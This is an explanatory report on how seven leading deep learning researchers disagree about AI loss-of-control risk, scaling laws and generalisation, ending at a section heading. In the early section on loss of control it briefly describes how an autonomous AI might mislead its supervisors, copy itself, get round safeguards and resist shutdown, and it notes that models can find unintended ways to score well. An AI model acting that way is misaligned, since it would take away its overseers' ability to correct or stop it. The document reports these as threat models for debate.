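# What Divides the Second Generation of Deep Learning Leaders on AI Risk

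## The seven researchers and what they disagree about

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called on developers to improve their models more slowly. Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, endorsed the proposal's direction but said its details needed work (The Tribune, *Direction is correct*). Andrew Ng, who helped start the research group Google Brain, told Bloomberg TV that warnings of human extinction were "much more science fiction than science" (Constantin, *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*, 2026).

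All three men belong to the second generation of deep learning, the researchers who entered the field around its revival, between about 2006 and 2016, and went on to lead it. Deep learning uses neural networks with many layers. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. It learns to recognise a cat, for example, through training rather than from rules written by a programmer. During training, an algorithm compares the network's output with the output its developers want, adjusts each parameter slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio had worked on the method for decades while most of their colleagues pursued other approaches. The second generation arrived as it began to work, and built laboratories and companies on it.

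Many of them now disagree about whether AI could escape human control. This report follows the dispute through seven of them: Ilya Sutskever, Amodei, Hassabis, Shane Legg, Andrej Karpathy, Ng and Fei-Fei Li. Each has greatly influenced which AI systems exist and has a public record on most of the disputed questions. They are not a representative sample of AI researchers, since people who start laboratories probably differ from other researchers.

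### How the seven entered the field

Li, a computer-vision researcher, led the construction of ImageNet, a collection of millions of labelled photographs that she and her colleagues first presented in 2009. She is a professor at Stanford. In 2024 she co-founded and became chief executive of World Labs, which builds models of three-dimensional space.

Sutskever entered the field as Hinton's student in Toronto. He, Hinton and Alex Krizhevsky built the network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition by a wide margin and turned the rest of the field towards deep learning. He co-founded OpenAI in 2015, left in 2024 to found Safe Superintelligence, and became its chief executive in 2025.

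Karpathy did his doctorate under Li, became a founding member of OpenAI and then directed AI at Tesla. In May 2026 he joined Anthropic to help launch a team that uses the company's model, Claude, to speed up research on pretraining, the first stage of training a model (Axios, *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic*).

Ng taught machine learning at Stanford before he helped start Google Brain in 2011 and the online-course company Coursera in 2012. He has since founded DeepLearning.AI, which teaches AI skills, and AI Fund, which starts AI companies.

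Amodei began as a biologist. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he recalled that he moved into AI in 2014 because its progress had convinced him it would become the best way to speed up medical research, and that he was working on its risks by 2016. He co-founded Anthropic in 2021 and runs it.

Hassabis designed video games and earned a doctorate in neuroscience before founding DeepMind in 2010 with Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. He stepped down as chief executive on 5 August 2026 and became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet, as Nolan reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (2026). He still leads the drug-discovery company Isomorphic Labs, according to Gizmodo's *Google DeepMind Boss Demis Hassabis Steps Down From CEO Role*.

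Legg came to the field through theory. His 2008 doctoral thesis was on machine superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. In 2023 he was Chief AGI Scientist at Google DeepMind. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can, though the seven researchers do not all define it the same way.

Their careers overlap a good deal. Li taught Karpathy, who then helped found OpenAI with Sutskever, and Ng worked with Amodei early in Amodei's career. So it seems unlikely that they disagree because they haven't heard each other's arguments. Their jobs also don't reveal their beliefs about AI risk. Karpathy explained his move to Anthropic by saying that the next few years of research on language models would be "especially formative" and that he wanted to get back to research, which doesn't show what he thinks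 about extinction.

### Training, alignment and loss of control

Developers first pretrain a modern language model to predict what comes next at each point in an enormous amount of text, adjusting its parameters slightly after each error. Predicting that much text well requires grammar, facts and a fair amount of reasoning, so the model gains most of its knowledge and ability at this stage. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model attempts tasks and receives scores from a procedure such as a person's judgement or an automatic test of whether code runs. Training then makes the behaviour that scored well more likely.

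Much of the worry about control arises because this procedure lets developers choose the score and the examples, but not the behaviour directly. A model can find ways to score well that nobody had in mind. Developers also cannot simply read a model's aims from its network, because whatever aims it has are spread across billions of numbers.

Alignment is the work of closing that gap by making an AI system's aims and behaviour match what its developers and users intend. The word has that meaning here, but newspapers often use it more broadly. In September 2026, for instance, the Indian Express explained it as making sure that an AI system does what is best for humans. If the user were a tyrant, a system that faithfully carried out his orders would count as aligned only under the narrower definition.

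Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems whose actions matter. Axios, in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, described how an AI system with enough autonomy might bring this about by misleading its supervisors, copying itself, getting round its safeguards and resisting being switched off. Constantin noted that a recital of the EU's AI Act lists unintended problems of control, and models that copy themselves, among the systemic risks of AI. Loss of control is a narrower category than "AI catastrophe", because a terrorist who used an obedient chatbot to design a virus would cause a catastrophe without anyone losing control of the chatbot.

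### What counts as a crux

A crux is a claim that someone's conclusion depends on, so changing their mind about the claim would change the conclusion too. The word comes from double crux, a discussion technique developed by the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that teaches reasoning at workshops. Two people who disagree about a claim A look for a second claim B that they also disagree about, such that the person who believes A would give it up if B turned out false, and the person who denies A would accept it if B turned out true.

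CFAR's own example concerns school uniforms. One parent wants them because she thinks they make it harder for rich and poor pupils to judge one another by their clothes. Another parent opposes them and thinks pupils will just compare shoes and phones instead. If each would switch sides on learning that the other was right about clothes and class, they have found a double crux. They still disagree about uniforms, but they agree on what would settle the matter, and they could look at schools that have introduced uniforms to find out.

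Parents arguing about school uniforms say many things that aren't cruxes. "Let children be children" is a slogan that shows which side the speaker is on but contains no claim the other parent can check. "You only want uniforms because you own a clothes shop" is a claim about motive, and it could be true even if uniforms do everything their supporters hope. "The school should fix its roof first" expresses a difference of emphasis, and two parents could disagree about it even if they agreed on every fact about uniforms.

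The AI dispute includes slogans, claims about motive and differences of emphasis, as well as factual disagreements. "Science fiction" is a slogan unless the person using it names the step in the argument that is fictional. Ng also made a claim about motive when he said that the industry stokes fear to win publicity and shape regulation. Constantin's outlet had examined the wave of alarmed posts Ng had in mind and found people imitating one another, with no sign of a campaign. Even if Ng were right about a campaign, that wouldn't show whether AI systems can escape control. Motives would be a poor guide anyway, because all seven researchers have careers and money tied up in AI. Differences of emphasis can be harder to separate from factual disagreements. In 2023, AI ethics researchers such as Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender objected that talk of future threats distracted from present misuse.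 They were partly ranking problems, but they also called the future threats hypothetical. Whether those threats are real is a factual question, and the answer could change a conclusion about AI risk.

The technique assumes two people searching together in good faith. Published interviews and essays are weaker material because they often show which claims a speaker relies on, but only sometimes which of those claims would change the speaker's mind if it proved false.

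### The argument for serious risk

The case for treating loss of control as a serious risk has four premises.

1. Current methods will reach general intelligence.
2. They will reach it soon, within years rather than many decades.
3. Systems that capable will act on goals of their own, meaning goals that neither their developers nor their users gave them.
4. The ordinary course of development will not solve alignment before such systems arrive.

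Loss of control is therefore a serious risk, meaning one large enough to change what developers and governments ought to do, even if it is unlikely.

Some of these premises matter more than others. If current methods stalled and somebody found a better one five years later, anyone who had worried about control would still have about as much reason to worry. The claim about current methods therefore matters mainly because it supports expecting general intelligence soon and thinking that safety experiments on today's models will still apply to the systems that pose the risk. Timing matters because it determines how long researchers have to work on alignment. Hassabis wrote in August 2026 that AGI felt "close at hand", as 9to5Google (2026) reported; if he is right, they have little time.

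The premises about goals and about alignment are closer to cruxes in the strict sense. If very capable systems never form goals of their own, they remain tools, and the danger comes from the people who use them. If ordinary engineering solves alignment in time, the systems may pursue goals with great skill, but people will have chosen those goals. Amodei thinks people can influence whether alignment succeeds. In his view, whether developers lose control of a model depends on how carefully they train it, how well they can look inside it, and whether they hold it back, voluntarily or because a law requires it, when something looks wrong. Because he thinks the size of the risk depends on how people build AI, he can accept that the risk is serious and keep building.

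Since the conclusion needs all four premises together, uncertainty compounds. Let *p*₁ to *p*₄ be the probabilities that someone gives to the premises, each on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. The probability that all four hold is then

*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄.

In an invented example, one person gives each of four premises a 90 per cent chance of being true, and another gives each 60 per cent. The first arrives at about 66 per cent for the whole chain and the second at about 13 per cent. Both think each premise more likely true than false, yet one expects the whole chain to hold and the other considers it improbable. CFAR counts such a gap in confidence as a disagreement, and it warns that a person may have many partial cruxes, none of which decides the matter alone.

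Ng's disagreement with the argument cannot be gradual in this way. According to Constantin, he told a US Senate forum in December 2023 that the odds of AI causing human extinction were roughly one in 10 million over a century. Over that period, it hardly matters whether general intelligence arrives soon, so one path to extinction has four steps: someone builds general intelligence by some method, it acts on goals of its own, alignment fails, and the loss of control kills everyone. Four probabilities can multiply to one in 10 million only if at least one of them is below 2 per cent. It is therefore fair to ask which step Ng considers close to impossible, whatever his reasoning.

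The 25 per cent chance that Amodei gave Axios in 2025 was of things going "really, really badly", which includes much more than extinction. The ratio between his figure and Ng's therefore overstates how far apart the two men are, by an amount nobody can calculate from what they said.

### Why openness is a different kind of question

The seven also have to take a position on openness, which is separate from the chain of premises. A developer can publish a model's trained parameters, known as open weights, so that anyone can run and modify the model. The usual argument for doing this is that it guards against concentration of power, in which a few companies, governments or people control the most capable AI. This is a rival concern to loss of control. Perfect alignment would not remove the danger and might make it worse, because a small group would then own systems that did exactly as it wished.

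The researchers also disagree about how to respond to the risk. Rules meant to prevent loss of control, such as licences or compulsory testing, cost money to comply with, and large companies can afford this more easily than small ones. Ng made this point at the 2023 Senate forum, saying that big companies hype fear to obtain rules that would "pull up the ladder" against new entrants. But developers cannot recall a model's weights after publishing them, so a dangerous flaw discovered later stays in circulation.

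Amodei also fears concentration, but he sees the danger in a different place. According to Semafor's summary of his long January 2026 essay, AI might seize power itself, autocratic states might use it for repression, and individuals might use it to make biological weapons; democracies therefore had to move fast enough to outpace autocracies and carefully enough to avoid a catastrophe. Someone could accept all four claims and still not trust any small group of laboratories to hold the technology, or accept only the claim about biological weapons and still want tight control of model weights.

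### The 2023 statement on extinction

The most direct public record of where the seven stood on the danger itself dates from 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement. Its signatories held that reducing the risk that AI causes human extinction should be "a global priority", like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed it on the day of release, Roose reported in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (2023).

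Four of the seven signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*: Hassabis, Amodei, Sutskever and Legg. Karpathy, Ng and Li are not among the several hundred names displayed with it. The displayed list is incomplete, so a missing name is good evidence, but not proof, that someone didn't sign. Ng's absence is consistent with what he told the Senate forum later that year. Karpathy's and Li's absence is very weak evidence of their views, since people decline to sign open letters for many reasons. The older generation was also divided. Hinton and Bengio head the list, while LeCun is not among the names displayed.

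Signing the one-sentence statement committed a person to less than the four-premise argument does. The statement gives no probability, so someone who put the risk at 1 per cent could sign it in good conscience. It also specifies no mechanism, so it covers extinction through an engineered virus as well as through systems that nobody can stop. The organisers intended this. Their preamble explained that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that the statement was meant to show how many experts shared that concern.

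The sentence also didn't specify a remedy. Earlier in 2023, Bengio, Elon Musk and others had signed another open letter, which asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Amodei did not sign it. According to The Indian Express, he said in 2026 that the models of the time were too weak to act coherently as agents or to deceive anyone much, and that slowing down to study their alignment would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria.

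## Does scaling current methods lead to general intelligence?

The argument for serious risk begins with the premise that current methods will reach general intelligence. "Current methods" here mostly means scaling, which is improving a model by using more computation, data and parameters, without a new learning method. People who argue about scaling often treat three separate claims as one.

- Scaling keeps improving models.
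- Scaling alone is enough to reach general intelligence.
- Scaling is enough once researchers add a few ideas that they can reasonably expect to find.

Almost none of the seven dispute that scaling keeps improving models. Amodei comes closest to believing that scaling alone is enough. Hassabis, Legg, Karpathy and Sutskever expect to need more ideas, though the one Sutskever has in mind is a big one. A researcher who says scaling works and one who says something is missing may well agree about how good next year's model will be. They disagree mostly about whether general intelligence requires anything besides scale, and how hard it would be to find.

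### What the scaling law predicts

The best-known evidence that scaling works is a formula. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text, and looked for a rule linking those two quantities to how well each model predicted text. They settled on

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵅ + *B*/*D*ᵝ

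*L* is the loss, a measure of prediction error. A model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the actual next token, averaged over a large amount of text, so lower is better. *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data.

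*E* is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. Nobody can be certain what word follows "she opened the". *A*/*N*ᵅ is the extra loss due to the model's limited size, and *B*/*D*ᵝ is the extra loss due to its limited training data. *A* and *B* set how large these extra losses are, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as the model and its data grow. The best fit had *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

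The team trained its model, Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens. With those numbers, the size penalty is 0.083 and the data penalty is 0.163, so the predicted loss is about 1.94. With ten times the parameters and ten times the data, the penalties fall to 0.038 and 0.086, and the predicted loss falls to about 1.81. Training takes roughly 6 × *N* × *D* arithmetic operations, so this improvement requires a hundred times as much computation.

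The typical probability that the model gives to the correct next token (the geometric mean) rises only from about 14 to 16 per cent, but the part of the loss above *E*, which is the only part that training can reduce, has halved. Small gains per token also multiply over a longer text. The larger model would give a real passage of a hundred tokens a probability roughly 200,000 times higher than the smaller one would. A second hundredfold increase would halve the remaining penalties again, so the returns diminish but don't stop.

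The exact constants are uncertain. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 data points from the colours and positions of dots in one of the 2022 charts and refitted the formula. They found that the original team had rounded β too much and that its fitting program had stopped before reaching the best answer. With the corrected constants, the same hundredfold step lowers the loss from about 1.97 to 1.89. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) also reports tests in which the formula's predictions got worse as the gap in computation widened between the small runs used to fit it and the large runs being predicted. The loss after a hundredfold step is therefore only an estimate, but none of this casts doubt on the general finding that loss falls smoothly with scale.

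### Why loss does not show which abilities will appear

The 2022 team compared Chinchilla with Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters. Both used the same amount of computation, but Chinchilla was a quarter of the size and was trained on about four times as much text. It predicted text better than Gopher on every section of a large, varied test collection. On exam questions in 57 subjects, it averaged 67.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 60.0 per cent for Gopher.

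Yet Chinchilla did worse than Gopher in four of the 57 subjects, including college mathematics and formal logic. Some of this may be noise, since each subject has a limited number of questions. Still, no one could have predicted which subjects would improve from Chinchilla's lower loss alone. Forecasters also underestimated the overall pace. They had expected the best score on these questions to reach 63.4 per cent by June 2023, and Chinchilla passed that mark more than a year early.

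Loss is only weakly linked to particular abilities, partly because it is an average over all tokens. The decisive step in a proof may take up a dozen tokens in a document of thousands, so a model that learns to find such steps barely lowers its loss. When a task has many steps, steady improvement on each step can also look like the sudden arrival of an ability. Suppose a task has 20 steps and any mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time will complete the task about 12 per cent of the time, but raising its accuracy on each step to 99 per cent raises its completion rate to about 82 per cent.

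The formula also covers only pretraining, not reinforcement learning, a later stage that developers now rely on heavily for reasoning and programming. Even within pretraining, developers don't always aim for the lowest loss. Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter minimises loss for a fixed amount of training compute, but, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, developers often train a small model on far more text than that because small models are cheaper to run.

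The scaling law is strong evidence that scaling keeps making models better at predicting text, but much weaker evidence about whether scaling alone is enough for general intelligence. Nobody knows what loss a generally intelligent system would have, or whether a low enough loss would guarantee general intelligence.

### Amodei's "big blob of compute"

Amodei's case for scale goes back to "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", a document he wrote in 2017 while at OpenAI. In February 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he still believed it. According to the hypothesis, clever new techniques matter much less than researchers tend to think. The factors that matter are the amount of raw computation, the quantity, quality and breadth of the data, the length of training, an objective that can keep scaling, and numerical stability, which keeps a large training run from breaking down.

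For Amodei, the objectives that can go on scaling include predicting the next token and earning reward for reaching a goal, as in reinforcement learning. He therefore means more by scaling than the two quantities in the formula, and he does not see the industry's move towards reinforcement learning as a sign that scaling failed.

Amodei points out that critics have repeatedly said larger models would never acquire some ability, such as reasoning, and that larger models have then acquired it. He also says that performance in reinforcement learning improves steadily with more training, much as it did in pretraining. His argument depends most on a premise about generalisation, meaning good performance on cases unlike those in training. Early language models learned from narrow collections of text and generalised poorly. They began to generalise well when developers trained them on a broad sweep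 of the internet. Amodei expects reinforcement learning to follow the same course as developers move from competition mathematics to programming and then to many other kinds of task.

This is a reasonable extrapolation, but it's hard to say what would count against it, because it's unclear which discoveries count as scaling. _AGI, ASI, A*I_ (2026), an essay on whether AGI needs better algorithms, points out that reasoning models and tool use both arrived after GPT-4, and asks where the field would be if people had decided then that they needed nothing else. Amodei can answer that reinforcement learning was on his list in 2017. But a list that includes "an objective that can go on scaling" leaves room for many future inventions, and someone could credit almost any success to scale.

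Amodei's position also doesn't depend on scaling alone being enough. Patel pressed him on continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience after training ends. Amodei replied that models might not need it to become extremely capable, and that developers had a good chance of solving it within a year or two anyway. This brings him close to people who think a few ideas are missing. The main difference is that he expects those ideas to be easier to find.

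### Sutskever's "age of research"

Sutskever set out the best-known objection in Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever* (2025). He called the years from 2012 to 2020 an age of research and those from 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, when companies all followed the same recipe because spending more money on it was almost sure to bring some results. He thinks research is now returning, "just with big computers". Another hundredfold increase, like the one in the worked example, would make a difference, but he does not believe it would transform everything.

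His reasons come to roughly this:

1. Models generalise far worse than people. They need much more experience to learn something, and what they learn carries over less reliably.
2. People have this advantage even in mathematics and programming, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. It probably comes from a better way of learning, then, and not from inborn knowledge.
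3. More of the current kind of training will not supply that better way of learning.
4. The system worth building needs it. Sutskever dislikes the term AGI, because a human being does not already know how to do every job. He pictures superintelligence as something like a brilliant 15-year-old who could learn any of them.

Sutskever supported the first premise by comparing two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best in the world. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career. Sutskever thinks models resemble the first student, only more so, because developers collect every competition problem they can find and then generate more. He suspects that developers, without quite meaning to, also design training tasks that resemble the tests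 they want to do well on. That would explain why a model can do very well on hard tests but, when a user asks it to fix a bug, introduce a second bug and then bring back the first.

In his second premise, Sutskever grants that evolution may give people a great deal of help with seeing and moving, which might be why a teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours. His argument depends on skills that our ancestors didn't need. Someone could still reply that evolution built a good general learner and that pretraining is the machine's substitute for evolution, so it is unfair to compare a model's whole training with one person's lifetime. But anyone who makes this reply accepts that people are born with a better learning method, and a developer would still have to find that method or reproduce its effects.

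Sutskever disagrees with Amodei mostly about the third premise, which is also the one he gave the least support for. Amodei thinks that a wide enough range of training tasks will produce good generalisation, whereas Sutskever thinks that developers need a method that gets more out of each task. He cited no experiment in which breadth had failed, and he declined to describe his alternative, saying that researchers no longer discuss all their ideas freely. He also mentioned that a human neuron may do more computation than people think. If so, part of the gap between people and models might be due to scale, which would support the other side.

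In his interview with Patel, Sutskever predicted that what companies were doing would "go some distance and then peter out". A few days later he clarified on X that current methods would keep bringing improvements and would not stall, but that something important would still be missing. The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025) described this as walking back his comments. The retreat was smaller than that suggests, since he had also told Patel that the technology would continue to improve. He dropped the suggestion of a stall but kept his claim about generalisation. Citing him as saying that scaling is over is therefore wrong, or at least outdated.

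His company, Safe Superintelligence, has not abandoned scale either. Nvidia invested in it in July 2026, and the two companies said its computing capacity would grow tenfold within a year, as The Insider's *Nvidia вложила несколько миллиардов долларов в ИИ-стартап экс-научного директора OpenAI Ильи Суцкевера* (2026) reported. Sutskever said the laboratory was focusing on overlooked aspects of how the human brain works. In August, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) relayed speculation that the company had built a model that keeps learning by changing its parameters as it reads. The speculation rested on a tweet and unnamed experts, which is too little to show that anyone has solved the problem.

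### What Karpathy, Hassabis and Legg think is missing

Karpathy gave a more detailed list of shortcomings in October 2025, also in an interview with Patel. He said that models could not remember what a user had told them and build on it, that they handled images, sound and other kinds of input unevenly, and that they were poor at operating a computer as a person does. He also thought they were not yet intelligent enough. He judged these problems difficult but tractable, and guessed that solving them would take about a decade. Within a few months, he was describing programming agents much more favourably.

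He explained the shortcomings by saying that developers are building ghosts, not animals. Evolution has shaped the brain an animal is born with, which is why a newborn zebra can run almost at once. Developers can't rerun evolution, so they use pretraining as a workable substitute, which he called a "crappy evolution". Pretraining teaches networks to imitate text from the internet, and the result is a purely digital imitation of people with an odd mixture of strengths.

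Karpathy's ghost comparison is a warning against assuming that a model which matches people on one task will match them on similar ones. He didn't claim that ghosts can't become generally intelligent, and the comparison doesn't imply it, since aeroplanes are poor imitations of birds and fly much faster. His example came from writing nanochat, a small program for training a chatbot. He had arranged the code in an unusual way, and the AI programming tools kept misunderstanding it and trying to change it to the standard arrangements in their training data. He suspects that models rely too heavily on memorised knowledge, and would like developers to separate out a smaller "cognitive core" that can reason without it.

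Karpathy and Sutskever also criticize the same weakness in reinforcement learning. A model may take thousands of steps towards an answer before it receives a single score, and training then credits or blames every step, including wrong turns that happened to end well. Karpathy compared this to sucking supervision through a straw. Sutskever would address it with a value function, a running estimate of how well the attempt is going. A chess player who loses a piece, for example, doesn't have to finish the game to know that something went wrong. But Sutskever thinks a value function would only let models learn the same things faster, so it can't be the missing principle he has in mind.

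Hassabis has fewer doubts about current methods than either of them. In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*, Kantrowitz (2026) asked him in January whether those methods had reached their limit. Hassabis answered that known techniques still had plenty of room to improve, though there was some truth in the worry about running out of data. He said it remained to be seen whether scaling up existing ideas would be enough for AGI but, if pushed, he would guess that one or two more big innovations were necessary. He was sure that large foundation models, the big general-purpose models in use today, would be a key component of the final system, and wondered only whether they would be the sole component. LeCun, by contrast, considers such models a dead end.

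Hassabis names continual learning, better memory and long-term planning as gaps in current systems. At a summit in New Delhi in February, he complained that developers train models, freeze them and then release them (Observer, *DeepMind's Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs*, 2026). He also called today's systems "jagged intelligences" because a model that can win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad may still get elementary mathematics wrong when a question is worded in a particular way. In the same talk, he said that coming up with the right question is much harder than solving a conjecture, and that he expects AGI to be able to do both (Sharma, *Current AI systems lack consistency, continual learning, says DeepMind CEO*, 2026).

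These are demanding criteria, because Hassabis defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities that people have. Legg sets a lower bar for what he calls minimal AGI, which is a system that can do the cognitive tasks that people can typically do. The two could therefore agree about the technology and still disagree about whether it had reached AGI. Legg told Patel in 2023 that he saw relatively clear paths to fixing the shortcomings he knew of in AI systems, including the lack of episodic memory (memory of particular events). In December 2025, on Google DeepMind's podcast, he still listed continual learning and some kinds of visual reasoning as weak points, but he did not present them as barriers to further progress.

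### Li on spatial intelligence and Ng on the work behind training

Li's objection is that language models learn too little about the physical world. In her November 2025 essay *From Words to Worlds*, she argued that human thought grew out of perceiving and acting in physical space, and called language models "wordsmiths in the dark". She thinks they lack spatial intelligence, the ability to understand, imagine and act in a three-dimensional world. A model without it may describe a kitchen well but fail to work out whether the table would fit through the door.

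Li thinks more text won't fix this, and more video alone may not either. Developers usually turn images and video into a sequence of tokens, which she argues makes simple tasks needlessly hard, such as counting the different chairs in a short video. She thinks researchers therefore need new architectures that represent space directly. They also need a training objective for world models that is as simple as predicting the next token, and nobody has found one yet. Li believes that scale matters, but that the field doesn't yet have the right methods to scale.

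Li's argument is stronger for robots than for general intelligence. Programming, law, mathematics and persuasion require little sense of space, and a system that excelled at them could do most intellectual work, and a lot of harm, even if it were very bad at handling physical objects. It isn't clear whether Li thinks such a system is possible without spatial intelligence, because she has mostly avoided the question by showing little interest in the term AGI.

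Ng told NBC News in late 2025 that AI was both amazing and highly limited, and that present training recipes were too complicated and manual to lead all the way to AGI by themselves. Users don't see the months people spend preparing data to give a model a new skill. This fits Sutskever's picture of the over-practised student, although Ng draws calmer conclusions. His argument would be much weaker if AI systems took over the data preparation, a possibility Amodei takes seriously.

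Early in 2026, Ng proposed what he called a Turing-AGI Test in his newsletter *The Batch*. A system would get a computer with internet access and ordinary software, and a judge would give it several days of the kind of work skilled professionals do remotely. The developers would not know the tasks in advance. This condition addresses the central problem in this debate by making the test harder to prepare for than one with fixed tasks.

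### The results of 2026

Most of these arguments date from before the spring of 2026, and models have improved a great deal since then. The most relevant test is ARC-AGI-3, which the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation released in March. It places a system in small game-like environments without instructions, so it has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. People can solve all of the environments. The best score by a leading model was 0.50 per cent when the test was released, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16 per cent in July.

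*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which the foundation published in September, reports that the model scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the provider's adapter. A harness is the software that passes observations to a model and carries out the actions it chooses. The foundation uses the same standard harness for every developer and treats it as the fair basis for comparison. The adapter used features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in view during a long session. The same model got both scores, which suggests that much of what Astra lacked on the standard harness was a good way to keep track of information. Memory is one of the gaps that Karpathy and Hassabis listed, and developers seem to have filled part of it here with software around the model, without a new theory of learning.

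Scores in mathematics rose just as steeply. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems from the organisation Epoch AI. When Epoch launched it in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of its 50 problems. In September 2026, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI, Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected set of 43, then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch declared the test saturated, meaning that its scores no longer distinguished the best models. The change in the problem set is too small to explain the increase.

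On 8 September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof, produced by an unreleased OpenAI system, that a smooth three-dimensional fluid flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. The question, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations that describe how fluids flow, had been open for roughly 90 years. About 10,000 agents worked on it for 88 hours and generated roughly 130 billion tokens, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* (2026). Their combined working time was about a century.

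The proof looks sound, though the formal process isn't complete. OpenAI published a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. People still have to confirm that the statement proved in Lean is the one mathematicians care about. At the time of the announcement, the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, had not accepted it. Two weeks later, NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that mathematicians believed the proof to be technically correct but had learned little from its 166 dense pages.

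It is less certain where the ideas came from. Two mathematicians had been working on a closely related problem, and OpenAI began its attempt after hearing rumours of their success. *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026) described how mathematicians in the area had also used Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, with unpublished drafts. OpenAI said that its staff and agents had not looked at those researchers' private data, but it could not rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products had helped improve its models. Nobody has shown that the drafts reached the model that found the proof. Howlett (2026) reported in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that OpenAI denied all the allegations. The dispute matters for generalisation as well as credit, because a model that had seen the key idea in training would have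 had much less to discover.

On 6 October, OpenAI released a larger set of results, with 722 manuscripts covering 372 families of results, including solutions to hundreds of open questions. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* (2026), many of the proofs come with Lean versions, and OpenAI promised to add more. OpenAI acknowledged that the others could still contain errors. The average result took about as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the most powerful mode of OpenAI's chatbot. OpenAI also published how many problems the model had attempted, since a few hundred successes would be more impressive after a thousand attempts than after a million.

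### Do these results refute the claim of poor generalisation?

The several hundred new proofs, which cover a wide range of questions, refute one version of this view, that models can only rearrange solutions close to those in their training data. The suspicion about private drafts concerns only one area of mathematics, so it can't plausibly account for them all. Brute force doesn't explain them well either. The work on Navier–Stokes took a century of agent-time, which does look like brute force, but the average was three hours per result.

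Sutskever was making a different claim, about how much experience a model needs and how widely its skill then transfers. Mathematics is a poor test of this because a computer can check proofs, which lets developers give models almost unlimited practice with reliable scores. The student who trained for 10,000 hours should do well at it. Research problems are very different from competition problems, so the results do suggest that heavy practice in mathematics transfers further within mathematics than the comparison implied. But they provide very little evidence about whether it transfers to running a business or calming an angry customer. The work on the Navier–Stokes problem also doesn't meet Hassabis's harder requirement, because people posed the question long before any computer could attempt it.

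ARC-AGI-3 is stronger evidence against Sutskever, because its designers built it to measure how a system copes with unfamiliar rules. A rise from 0.50 to 62.7 per cent in six months, on the standard harness, is very hard to reconcile with the idea that models are fundamentally bad at this. His supporters can reply that once the format was public, a developer could have built thousands of similar games and trained on them. Sutskever had already suggested in 2025 that developers drift into doing such things. Outsiders don't know enough about Astra's training to say whether this happened. If it did, Astra may have learned how to play games of this type, which is a smaller achievement than learning how to learn.

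The same secrecy makes it hard to tell whether scaling is enough alone or needs a few new ideas. If OpenAI's mathematical model is just larger than its predecessors and was trained for longer, it supports Amodei's view. If it depends on a new method, it supports Hassabis's guess that innovations were necessary, but also suggests that they were not very hard to find. Outsiders would have seen the same results in 2026 in either case. Those results are evidence against the view that the current approach would soon stall, which Sutskever had suggested but withdrawn by the end of November 2025.

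A stricter version of Ng's test would be more decisive. Researchers would choose a field for which developers have published no benchmark and built no practice tasks, give a model the few weeks of instruction that a new employee would get, and see whether it becomes competent and stays so without retraining by its developer. Success would remove most of Sutskever's case. If models still failed after another hundredfold increase in computation and training on a much broader set of tasks, Amodei would have good reason to doubt that breadth produces generalisation. Neither man appears to have said publicly that such a result would change his mind, though each man's arguments imply fairly directly that it should.

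Even if Sutskever is right, his view offers little reassurance about loss of control, because he expects somebody to build the system he has in mind. A machine that learned any job as quickly as a gifted teenager would be more capable than anything Amodei's hypothesis strictly requires. Sutskever does think, though, that better generalisation might also make alignment easier.

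## How soon, and will AI speed up its own development?

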